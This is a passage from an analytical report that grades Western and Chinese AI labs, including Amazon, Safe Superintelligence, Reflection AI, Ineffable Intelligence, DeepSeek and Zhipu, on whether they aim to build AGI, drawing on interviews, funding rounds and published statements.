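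Suleyman announced this goal, so it is the stated aim of Microsoft AI, which trains the company's own MAI models. The rest of Microsoft mostly sells software and cloud computing, and much of the AI in those products still comes from OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would rather look for faster economic growth. He was objecting to how people measure AGI, not to building it. In March 2026 he relieved Suleyman of responsibility for the Copilot assistant to let him concentrate on models and superintelligence, so Microsoft's goal seems, if anything, firmer in 2026 than when Suleyman announced it.

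### Amazon, where AGI is the name of a department

Fitzgerald and colleagues did not include Amazon in their 2020 survey, but by 2023 the company had a team named AGI. Rohit Prasad led the team from that year as head scientist of artificial general intelligence and oversaw Amazon's Nova models, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025). In December 2024 Amazon added the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, built around several dozen people from the start-up Adept.

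In December 2025 Jassy combined the AGI team with Amazon's chip design and quantum computing teams under Peter DeSantis, who had been at the company for 27 years. The memo, which Amazon published, refers to "the team we've called 'AGI'". Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of frontier model research, which builds the base models. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, the robotics company whose goal of "universal AI" was too narrow to count as equivalent to AGI.

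Much of the organisation has since gone. David Luan, who ran the San Francisco lab, left in February 2026. GeekWire reports that in July Amazon laid off staff in the AGI organisation and closed the San Francisco site, where about 80 people had worked at its peak. In August the company reportedly stopped developing most of its Nova models, including the flagship Nova Premier, and moved resources to Abbeel's group, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*.

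Abbeel's group released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with the best closed models, and the results depend greatly on the task:

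| Test | Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming tasks) | 65.4 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 44.9 |

Amazon is near the frontier in ordinary programming but far behind on very long tasks, which matter more for AGI because they require a model to work independently. Its money and chips still qualify it as a frontier lab.

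One reason to think Amazon aims to build AGI is that it chose the department's name itself. It could have called the team "Foundation Models", but it chose AGI, put the term in a senior vice president's title and recruited under it. Amazon has also kept the name after the people who started with it left. After the July layoffs, a spokesperson still referred to "our AGI organization" and said that building large models "remains one of the most important things we're working on", as reported by Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*. DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy, told CNBC in June that Amazon's models weren't yet at the frontier on the largest and most demanding tasks, and that he wanted to build one of the most capable models on the market, according to a Chinese account of the interview by 茄子 (2026), in *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员*.

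Amazon's stated purpose for the department is one reason to doubt that the company aims to build AGI. The San Francisco lab had AGI in its name, but when Amazon announced it, the company said the aim was "practical AI that can actually do things for us" and making customers more productive. Jassy's memo mentions customers in nearly every paragraph. Ergo's selling points are its speed, its price and the control that businesses get from running it themselves, and Amazon has tuned it for the chips that it designs and rents out. Amazon might have built the same model if it only wanted to sell more cloud computing.

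A department's name is also weak evidence. It helps to recruit researchers who want to work on AGI but doesn't commit the company to building it, so it ranks with job advertisements, near the bottom of the ranking of evidence. Meta named a unit after superintelligence too, but its grade is based on Zuckerberg's statements about what the unit is trying to build. Neither Jassy's memo nor the July statement contains a comparable description.

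Amazon's layoffs don't show that it has quit the race to build the smartest AI, although The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* concludes that it has. Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs in October 2025 and kept pursuing the same goal. Amazon closed a lab that worked on agents and wound down some middling products, but it protected the group that trains base models. If AGI comes from better base models, as most of the other labs believe, Amazon may have become a more serious contender by shrinking its AGI organisation.

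A company's spending doesn't show whether it aims to build artificial general intelligence. Amazon expects to invest about $200 billion in 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. But that covers robots and satellites as well as AI, and many of the data centres are for customers such as Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars. Amazon could make a great deal of money from powerful AI without building any, by owning part of Anthropic and selling it chips.

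On balance, Amazon's aim to build AGI is inferred, and only weakly. No executive has stated it, and Amazon describes no system that would match people at most intellectual work, so it doesn't qualify for the two higher grades. But there is more evidence than the name AGI. Amazon has hired well-known researchers to train general models, kept that group going through two rounds of upheaval, and set out to match the best models in the world when it could simply have resold Anthropic's. Nor has anyone in charge denied that AGI is the goal. Amazon signed the Ergo announcement "Amazon Frontier Model Research". If the name AGI disappears from its organisation chart, Abbeel's group will probably go on doing the same work, so the grade should stay the same.

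## Newer Western research labs founded to build AGI or superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence work only on building superintelligence, so their aims are much easier to assess than Amazon's. Reflection AI started with the same goal but now talks mostly about open-weight models. All three are "neolabs", the term Kahn (2026) uses in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* for AI companies launched in the past two years, many of them by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

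Kahn's claim that the neolabs' stated mission is superintelligence is too sweeping, because his list includes Thinking Machines Lab, which talks about AI that works with people. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is hard to classify as an AGI lab because LeCun rejects the term.

| Lab | Founders | Wording of the goal | Technical bet | Known funding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
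| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | "a safe superintelligence" | Undisclosed | $3 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Stated |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | "frontier open intelligence" | Large language models with heavy reinforcement learning | About $4.6 billion | Stated in 2025, vaguer since |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | "to make first contact with superintelligence" | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | Stated |
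| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and others | AI that people can customise and work with | Large models that users can adapt | At least $2 billion | Inferred, weakly |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others | Human-level AI, but not "AGI" | Models that learn how the physical world works | About $1 billion | Equivalent |

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. A month later he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

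"Straight-shot" means that SSI plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. Anthropic argues that a lab has to sell products to pay for compute at the frontier, but SSI relies on investors and says this insulates its research and safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It still plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it hasn't explained how anyone would check that safety was ahead.

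A lab that releases nothing learns nothing from users and gives everyone else no time to prepare. Sutskever partly conceded this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said SSI might release something earlier than planned, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because the world may need to see powerful AI in use to get ready for it.

The same interview is the best public evidence of SSI's technical approach. As 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises it, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks that more data, parameters and compute will still improve models but will probably not produce another leap like the last one. He sees the main problem as models generalising far worse than people. He described superintelligence as something like a very bright teenager who can learn any job quickly,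 rather than a system that can already do every job when its training ends. By OpenAI's definition, such a system might not count as AGI when SSI finished training it, because it wouldn't yet outperform anyone at economically valuable work.

SSI is keeping secret how it intends to fix generalisation. As of 26 November 2026, it had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

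The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI would release its first model in August. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, wrote that he had been trying the most important model of the year. He didn't name it, but 机器之心 and others thought his clues pointed to Sutskever. No SSI model appeared. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that published *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, has since cut its estimate of the chance that SSI shows anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%, and puts the chance that SSI stays silent through 2028 at 40%.

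Investors have still backed SSI, which raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation and another $2 billion the following spring at $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired Gross, after which Sutskever became chief executive. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," he told staff and investors in a letter in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025).

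A year later Sutskever wanted ten times as much compute. Nvidia (2026) announced on 27 July that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its next generation of chips, and Sutskever said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, but press reports such as eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion.

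### Reflection AI

Laskin and Antonoglou, both former DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in early 2024 and launched it publicly in March 2025, saying they were building superintelligent autonomous systems. They planned to begin with programming. *Partnering with Reflection*, an announcement by the early investor Sequoia, describes a company "on a mission to achieve superintelligence, starting with autonomous coding agents".

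By October 2025, Reflection AI had changed its pitch. *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* announced that the company had raised $2 billion and would build "frontier open intelligence accessible to all", without mentioning "AGI" or "superintelligence". Reflection now focuses on who controls AI, arguing that without open frontier models, a handful of closed labs will end up with the money, chips and researchers needed to build AI and lock everyone else out. It also argues that openness helps with safety because independent researchers can look for risks, but admits that making capable models widely available creates problems of its own.

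Reflection may have found an easier product to sell. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, point to Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. The US Department of Energy has agreed to use Reflection's models across its 17 national laboratories, and the company has signed a Pentagon deal for classified work, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

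Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, came out on 16 October 2026 with 501 billion parameters. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that it trails the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Reflection is marketing Beam as cheaper to use because it needs fewer tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, to finish a task.

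Reflection's founders stated at launch that they were pursuing superintelligence, and they haven't withdrawn that statement. The grade therefore stands, as it did for SpaceXAI, but with less confidence, because Reflection has rewritten its whole public case around a new goal. Lightspeed's *Reflection*, another investor's page, combines the two goals by saying that the company builds open models "to ensure superintelligence becomes accessible to all", though an investor's description isn't enough to count as the company's stated aim.

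Reflection AI may not stay independent. Nvidia was in early talks in October to invest more in the company or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Reflection also depends on a competitor, SpaceX, for its chips. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection pays SpaceX about $150 million a month to rent computing capacity, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

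### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and he has made the most radical technical bet of the three. He calls human data a fossil fuel and wants to train systems by reinforcement learning without human writing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns to do more of whatever earns a reward. Most labs now use this method to improve language models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

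In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin call the company's planned system a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. They say the company's mission is "to make first contact with superintelligence". Kahn also reports that its stated mission is superintelligence, so the grade doesn't rest only on an investor's account.

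AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a precedent for this. It became better than any human at Go and chess purely by playing against itself. But a computer can play millions of games of Go in perfect simulation, and every game ends with a clear winner. Medicine and business have neither advantage. In a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, Silver suggested taking rewards from real-world measurements, such as a person's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Such measurements could provide rewards, but learning from them could still be slow, because a patient takes weeks to recover however fast the computer is.

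Simulation is presumably meant to help with that, and Ineffable has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. FutureSearch expects the first public result around November 2027, most likely in games or simulated environments. A superhuman game player would be an achievement but not necessarily AGI, since DeepMind has built several that were not.

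Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round of any European start-up, at a valuation of about $5 billion. The British state owns a small stake through the British Business Bank, which put in $20 million, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invested a sum that DSIT (2026), the UK's technology ministry, declined to disclose. Ineffable's training cluster came online in June, and in September Kahn reported that six senior researchers and managers had joined as "cofounders". One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so Kahn expects Ineffable to automate some of its own research. Ineffable has published no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations.

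Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence is pursuing automated research more directly, aiming to build superintelligent AI that can improve itself. In February 2026 it was discussing a funding round at a $4 billion valuation, according to *Google DeepMind Pioneer David Silver Leaves to Found Superintelligence Startup*. That figure doesn't show how much money the lab has.

### Thinking Machines Lab and AMI Labs

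Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. The lab initially said it wanted to build systems that work collaboratively with people, instead of focusing solely on fully autonomous ones. That leaves room for AGI, since a system could collaborate with people and still match them at most intellectual tasks. The lab's first product, Tinker, was much more modest and let customers adapt existing open-weight models to their own needs.

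The best reason to suspect a larger goal is the amount of compute. Nvidia has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least one gigawatt of its systems, to train frontier models and to provide "customizable AI at scale". FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI in 2028 is a quarter of a gigawatt. A business that only adapted other people's models wouldn't need to train frontier models, but a company might train them because customers will pay for better ones, as with Amazon. Thinking Machines has neither said that its goal is an AGI-like system nor denied wanting one, so the evidence that it aims to build one is indirect and weak.

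AMI Labs has an aim equivalent to AGI, as LeCun's laboratory at Meta once did. LeCun rejects the term AGI because he objects to the word "general", not to building a machine that equals people, so AMI Labs does not belong in the disclaimed grade.

AMI (short for "advanced machine intelligence"), a Paris-based company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026, is continuing the research LeCun began at Meta. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text. LeCun wants a model that learns by observing the world, discarding details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and predicting the rest in a simplified form. It could then plan by predicting the likely results of different actions before choosing one. FutureSearch considers AMI the only neolab as unorthodox as Ineffable, but their approaches also differ, because Silver's system would learn mainly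 by acting and LeCun's mainly by observing.

### Does a lab with no public model count?

SSI doesn't have to publish accounts, so outsiders can't be sure how much it has raised or how many people it employs. FutureSearch adds up the three reported funding rounds and gets about $8 billion. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's money arrived, from the private investment database PitchBook, which would make the total about $12 billion. FutureSearch puts the staff at roughly 50, while 智东西 counted 33 people on LinkedIn.

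Outsiders know even less about SSI's research. SSI would look the same to them whether it had solved generalisation or was stuck. They can't test whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, and they might not notice if it changed its plans.

Nvidia got "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, which is some evidence that the research is promising. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use, so part of the investment will probably come back as revenue. Nvidia has also invested in Reflection, Ineffable and Thinking Machines. Ineffable's David Silver thinks AI should learn without human data, while Reflection trains large language models on it, so Nvidia can't be relying on one particular method being right.

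A lab with no public model can still count as a frontier lab if it has enough money and staff. Reflection's rent of $150 million a month gives a rough idea of how much money that takes. At that rate, before salaries, $8 billion would last SSI more than four years, while Ineffable's $1.1 billion would run out in about seven months. SSI therefore qualifies on its resources, although nobody can say how capable its models are. Ineffable and AMI Labs are trying to build AGI, but they are frontier labs only if their methods turn out to need far less compute than everyone else's.

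Requiring a public model before listing a lab would work badly for SSI, though it would exclude companies with nothing but a famous founder. If SSI sticks to its original plan, its first public model will be a superintelligence. FutureSearch thinks SSI will probably reach the frontier around 2030 without having shown the public anything.

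## DeepSeek, which puts AGI research ahead of products

Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that it aims to build AGI. He puts almost as little emphasis on products as Safe Superintelligence does. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek releases its models, so outsiders can see that it is a frontier lab. Its V4 model, launched in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news.

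### What Liang and DeepSeek have said in public

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced it would expand beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group, according to Fortune (2025). Regulators were putting pressure on High-Flyer at the time, and Fortune describes the change as a way to align with China's growing focus on AI, so curiosity may not have been the only motive.

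By January 2025 Liang had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the interviewer asked why a hedge fund would want to build large models. Liang said that many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next.

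The July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, is better evidence because Liang used the goal to explain a business decision. Most Chinese companies were copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang said that copying made sense for companies that wanted to release applications quickly, "but our destination is AGI", so DeepSeek had to find designs that got more ability out of limited resources. One result was multi-head latent attention, which cut a model's memory use to 5–13% of what the usual design needed. One young researcher had the idea, and a team spent months getting it to work. A company that only wanted to sell a chatbot would have had less reason to risk months of work on an untested design, although it would also have liked a cheaper model.

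ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's mission statement as "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and points out that it doesn't mention safety, competition or what is at stake for humanity. DeepSeek hasn't sold shares to the public, so there is no prospectus to compare the statement with.

*DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department" and advertised 33 positions. It told applicants that "humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" and that they could become a driving force behind it. The vacancies included engineers for pre-training data and for supercomputing clusters, whom a company needs in order to train larger models. This adds little to the interviews, but it shows that AGI was still DeepSeek's goal two years later.

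### The leaked investor meeting

The most detailed but least reliable account of DeepSeek's plans is a Chinese transcript that began to circulate in July 2026. It covers a four-hour online meeting between Liang and investors. Liang has not confirmed it, and everything known about the meeting is second-hand. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected answers and warns that they come from an unofficial recording and may contain errors.

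Parts of the text are evidently garbled. At one point an investor asks about getting DeepSeek's coding agent to the "office" level, and Liang replies that this is fairly certain but the "MIS" level is not. The Low Down explains "MIS" as the name of DeepSeek's own training software. More probably, the two men were talking about Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos, and a speech-recognition program transcribed the names incorrectly.

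The transcript's main message has some independent support. A month before the transcript circulated, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who said that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at an online meeting with investors in May. The source also said that Liang told them DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans to list the company, which would be an odd reaction if the transcript were forged. It is reasonable to trust the outline of the transcript, but not its exact words or figures, and DeepSeek's grade would be the same without it.

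### The reported route to AGI

Liang described a series of steps, each depending on the ones before it. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) gives the main sequence, and ChinaTalk adds the step at which AI takes over AI research.

1. **Chain-of-thought reasoning.** A model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it solve harder problems. DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, works this way.
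2. **Agents.** The model uses tools and carries out tasks with many stages. The industry is at this step now, and DeepSeek is concentrating on coding agents, partly because they speed up its own research.
3. **Continual learning.** The model goes on learning from experience after its training ends. Today's models generally need the user to supply the relevant background again for every task.
4. **Self-iteration.** The model develops the next version of itself.
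5. **Embodied intelligence.** AI works in the physical world through robots.

DeepSeek is trying to overcome the obstacle of continual learning. In the transcript, Liang compares a model with a new employee, who needs about two months to get to know a company and can then act on a brief instruction. A model doesn't get this learning period, so somebody has to tell it who everyone is each time. Sutskever's bright teenager can also learn on the job, and the zero scores that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded for long-term memory suggest that models lack this ability. Liang admitted that neither DeepSeek nor anyone else had found a method that works, though he said DeepSeek had many promising ideas.

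He was more confident about AI helping to build AI. He told investors that DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that helps its developers will get them to the next version sooner. He called this the fastest route to AGI. This is the same plan as Anthropic's "closing the loop", but at an earlier stage, because according to Liang the models still work only alongside people. He expects no sudden jump to AGI, but thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research.

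When asked what AGI should be able to do before it has a body, Liang said he hoped it could produce the next version of the model. This is the closest he comes to defining AGI, and a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at law or history would meet that definition.

Robots come last because he expects AI to do most of the work of building their intelligence, and because he sees them as the final goal. He considers them the goal because people need food, clothing and housing more than they need a computer.

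Liang sets aside video generation and world models, which predict how an environment will change, because he doesn't think they raise the upper limit of intelligence at this stage. LeCun is betting on the opposite view at AMI Labs, where learning how the physical world works comes first. Liang could well be wrong, but his choice is good evidence that he puts AGI research ahead of products, because DeepSeek is passing up a market. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from an AI conference in Shanghai, singles out video generation as the one kind of AI model that Chinese customers demonstrably pay to use.

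Two accounts agree that DeepSeek is working on multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, but they give different reasons. Li reports that DeepSeek will develop them for its products, while Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek considers them a prerequisite for AGI.

### Giving the strongest models away

In 2024 the Waves interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had started open and then closed their models. Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source." According to Li, Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek would keep its strongest models open and give the public the same models it uses internally.

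Liang can afford to do this because DeepSeek earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay to use its models on DeepSeek's own servers. It reportedly sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, and Liang doubts anyone else could run the same models as cheaply. He also said that consumers matter so little to DeepSeek that it once considered closing its chatbot.

If DeepSeek came near its goal under this policy, a model that could build its own successor would be available to every rival lab, every government and anyone else with enough chips. DeepSeek couldn't recall it, and users could retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions. An open release would also prevent one company from keeping AGI to itself and let outsiders measure how close DeepSeek had come. But access would still be far from equal, because people with more chips could run more copies. According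 to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with his investors, though he may have considered them.

There are reasons to doubt that DeepSeek would go through with it. Zuckerberg also favoured openness, but Meta later chose to keep a model closed. Liang may also not be free to decide. Press reports in July, which Graylin and colleagues cite, indicated that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Heads of Chinese labs said at the same conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models, so the plan may be narrower than the reports suggest, or officials may not have told them about it.

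### Who owns DeepSeek

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that it had no plans to raise money in the short term. DeepSeek raised money twice in 2026.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion) |
| Valuation afterwards | About 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | About 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) |
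| Largest known investors | Liang, with about 20 billion yuan | Tencent, and the battery maker CATL with its chairman, about 10 billion yuan each |
| State investors' share of the money | About 2% | About 27% |
| Votes | Liang kept full control | Undisclosed |

China's state semiconductor fund had been negotiating to lead the first round, according to ETO, but Jiang reports that Liang became the largest backer instead, with his own money. Liang would be unlikely to invest about $3 billion if AGI were only a slogan to him, although DeepSeek's rising valuation has also made this a very good investment.

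The second round brought in investors that The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* calls some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the brokerage Citic Securities, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarizes that article. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, reportedly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

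State investors nevertheless own little of DeepSeek. The second-round investors hold their shares through a single partnership that owns 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If state investors put in 27% of that money, their part comes to a little under 5% of DeepSeek, and the first round adds only about a quarter of one percent. Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" in July, before the second round, when this was literally true but the state held only that quarter of one percent. Private investors such as Tencent now hold considerably more than the state, and even the whole partnership voting together would be far short of a majority.

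AGI therefore remains Liang's goal despite the state's investment. He announced it three years before the state invested, when High-Flyer was paying for everything, and he kept full voting control when he first accepted outside investors. The new shareholders could replace the goal only if he gave up much of that control in October, and nothing suggests that he did.

The better argument for state influence rests on the Communist Party's power over a small lab, which it had before it owned any shares. In the transcript, Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent", meaning that DeepSeek has to earn its own money, but ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, given the party's power. In January 2025 Liang was already giving his opinions on government policy at an official symposium, and he later told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese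 hardware industry. Adapting models to those chips takes time away from continual learning, so Beijing's priorities can slow or redirect the work without changing its purpose.

Ordinary investors may turn out to be the greater distraction. They have put in most of the 105.5 billion yuan, and Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek is now expected to produce commercial results to match. Liang told investors that selling access to existing models could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. He offered this as a fallback, but shareholders may come to prefer it if they tire of waiting for continual learning.

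## Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun

Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun all say they aim to build AGI. They are four of the six "AI tigers", Chinese start-ups that set out to train their own large language models. The other two, Baichuan and 01.AI, have stopped training frontier models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so unlike DeepSeek, they already have public shareholders to satisfy.

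Like Liang, Zhipu's leaders use the English letters "AGI" when they speak or write in Chinese. "AGI" is less ambiguous than the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to AI built for one task. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) finds that official documents seem to use the Chinese term in that weaker sense. However, each founder still decides what "AGI" covers.

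| Company | Wording of the goal | Who and when | Technical route | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | "终点是AGI" ("the destination is AGI") | Tang Jie, July 2026 | Long tasks, teams of agents, models that train themselves | Stated |
| Moonshot AI | A "moonshot" to reach AGI | Yang Zhilin, explaining the company's name | Long context, then agents built on very large open-weight models | Stated |
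| MiniMax | To advance AI "towards AGI" | Company profile; Yan Junjie's pledge of July 2026 | Text, video, speech and music together | Stated |
| StepFun | AGI in three stages | Jiang Daxin, 2024 | Multimodal models leading to a world model | Stated |

### Zhipu's goal and its definition of AGI

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, grew out of a university laboratory in Beijing. Before its listing, it told investors that it was founded in 2019 to pursue AGI in China. In the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Zhipu's legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, the board calls the company a "native intelligent laboratory driven by the faith in AGI" and gives "enabling machines to think like humans" as the company's sole objective.

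A listed company is accountable to its regulator for such an announcement, so the announcement is nearly as good evidence as a prospectus. However, an auditor cannot verify the part that is a statement about faith.

The board also gives investors a formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". The formula can't be used to calculate a value, because the "upper bound of intelligence" has no unit, but it does explain why Zhipu thinks shareholders should want AGI. Zhipu can charge more per token for a more capable model, and it points out that customers kept coming after it raised the price of access to its models by 83%. It also reports a shortage of computing power, which would push prices up regardless of how capable the models were.

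Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described the goal more tentatively. He said on a podcast that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI really is ("探索AGI到底是什么"), which a company could do without building it.

Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu and teaches computer science at Tsinghua University, was more explicit in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026. 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) includes the full Chinese text. Tang writes that because the destination is AGI, short-term profit and industry fashions are only scenery along the way. He ends with "不登顶，就是失败" ("not reaching the summit is failure").

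His definition of AGI is far more demanding than most. He writes that AGI is "全人类智慧水平的总和", the sum of all humanity's intelligence, rather than the intelligence of one genius. It should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, which he calls the only standard for having reached AGI.

Tang's definition of AGI and his test for it don't fit together well. Relativity was largely one man's work, so a system could pass the test with the ability of a single genius, which he says is not AGI. He also describes superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI, but it is hard to see what would be left for it to do.

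Zhipu had a more gradual scale in December 2024, when its chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, set out five levels of AGI at a conference that 量子位 (2024), a Chinese technology outlet, organised:

1. Language, at which he said Zhipu was already very good.
2. Solving complex problems, as OpenAI's o1 model had begun to do.
3. Using tools, including operating a phone, computer or car through its screen as a person would.
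4. Learning by itself.
5. Surpassing humans, with the ability to investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

Tang's relativity standard belongs on the fifth level, so the top of the scale has hardly changed. A system that matched people at most intellectual tasks would be AGI by the usual definition, but Zhipu would presumably keep developing beyond that point.

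### Tang's three mountains and the "Touch High" plan

Tang names three "mountains" between today's models and AGI. His "Touch High" plan (摸高, jumping to touch a high mark) commits Zhipu to four lines of work over two years, three of which correspond to the mountains.

| Obstacle | What Tang wants models to do | What Zhipu plans to build |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Plan and carry out work lasting weeks, months or years, instead of answering one question at a time | A new memory architecture, so that a model learns and remembers throughout a project and can split a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of subtasks |
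| Fully autonomous agent systems | Direct themselves and cooperate around the clock, until a company can run without staff | A "society" of thousands of agents with different skills and personalities, which debate, review code and allocate resources |
| Self-evolution | Write the code, prepare the data and run the training for their own successors | A factory for synthetic data, contests between models, and a secure sandbox in which the system can rewrite its own code |

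To illustrate the value of long tasks, he describes a model that learns how a top security expert thinks, then uses that skill to look for flaws in software without getting tired.

In his letter to staff, Tang is clearer about what he wants than about how to get it, though a full research design wouldn't be expected there. Several of the planned answers are little more than the obstacles restated as projects. For instance, Zhipu plans to address models' inability to train themselves by working on models that do.

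Tang's most debatable claim is that ordinary progress is solving memory, continual learning and self-judgement, which researchers once thought needed a fundamentally new kind of AI. He argues that models now have something close to memory because they can take in very long texts and look things up, that frequent new releases come close to continual learning, and that the best models have begun to judge their own work.

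In the same summer, Liang reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that nobody had found a working method for continual learning. His example of the new employee supports his side. A new version of GLM every few months might know more about the world, but it would not have learned who everyone is at a particular company. Looking up that information would help, but only if somebody had written it down.

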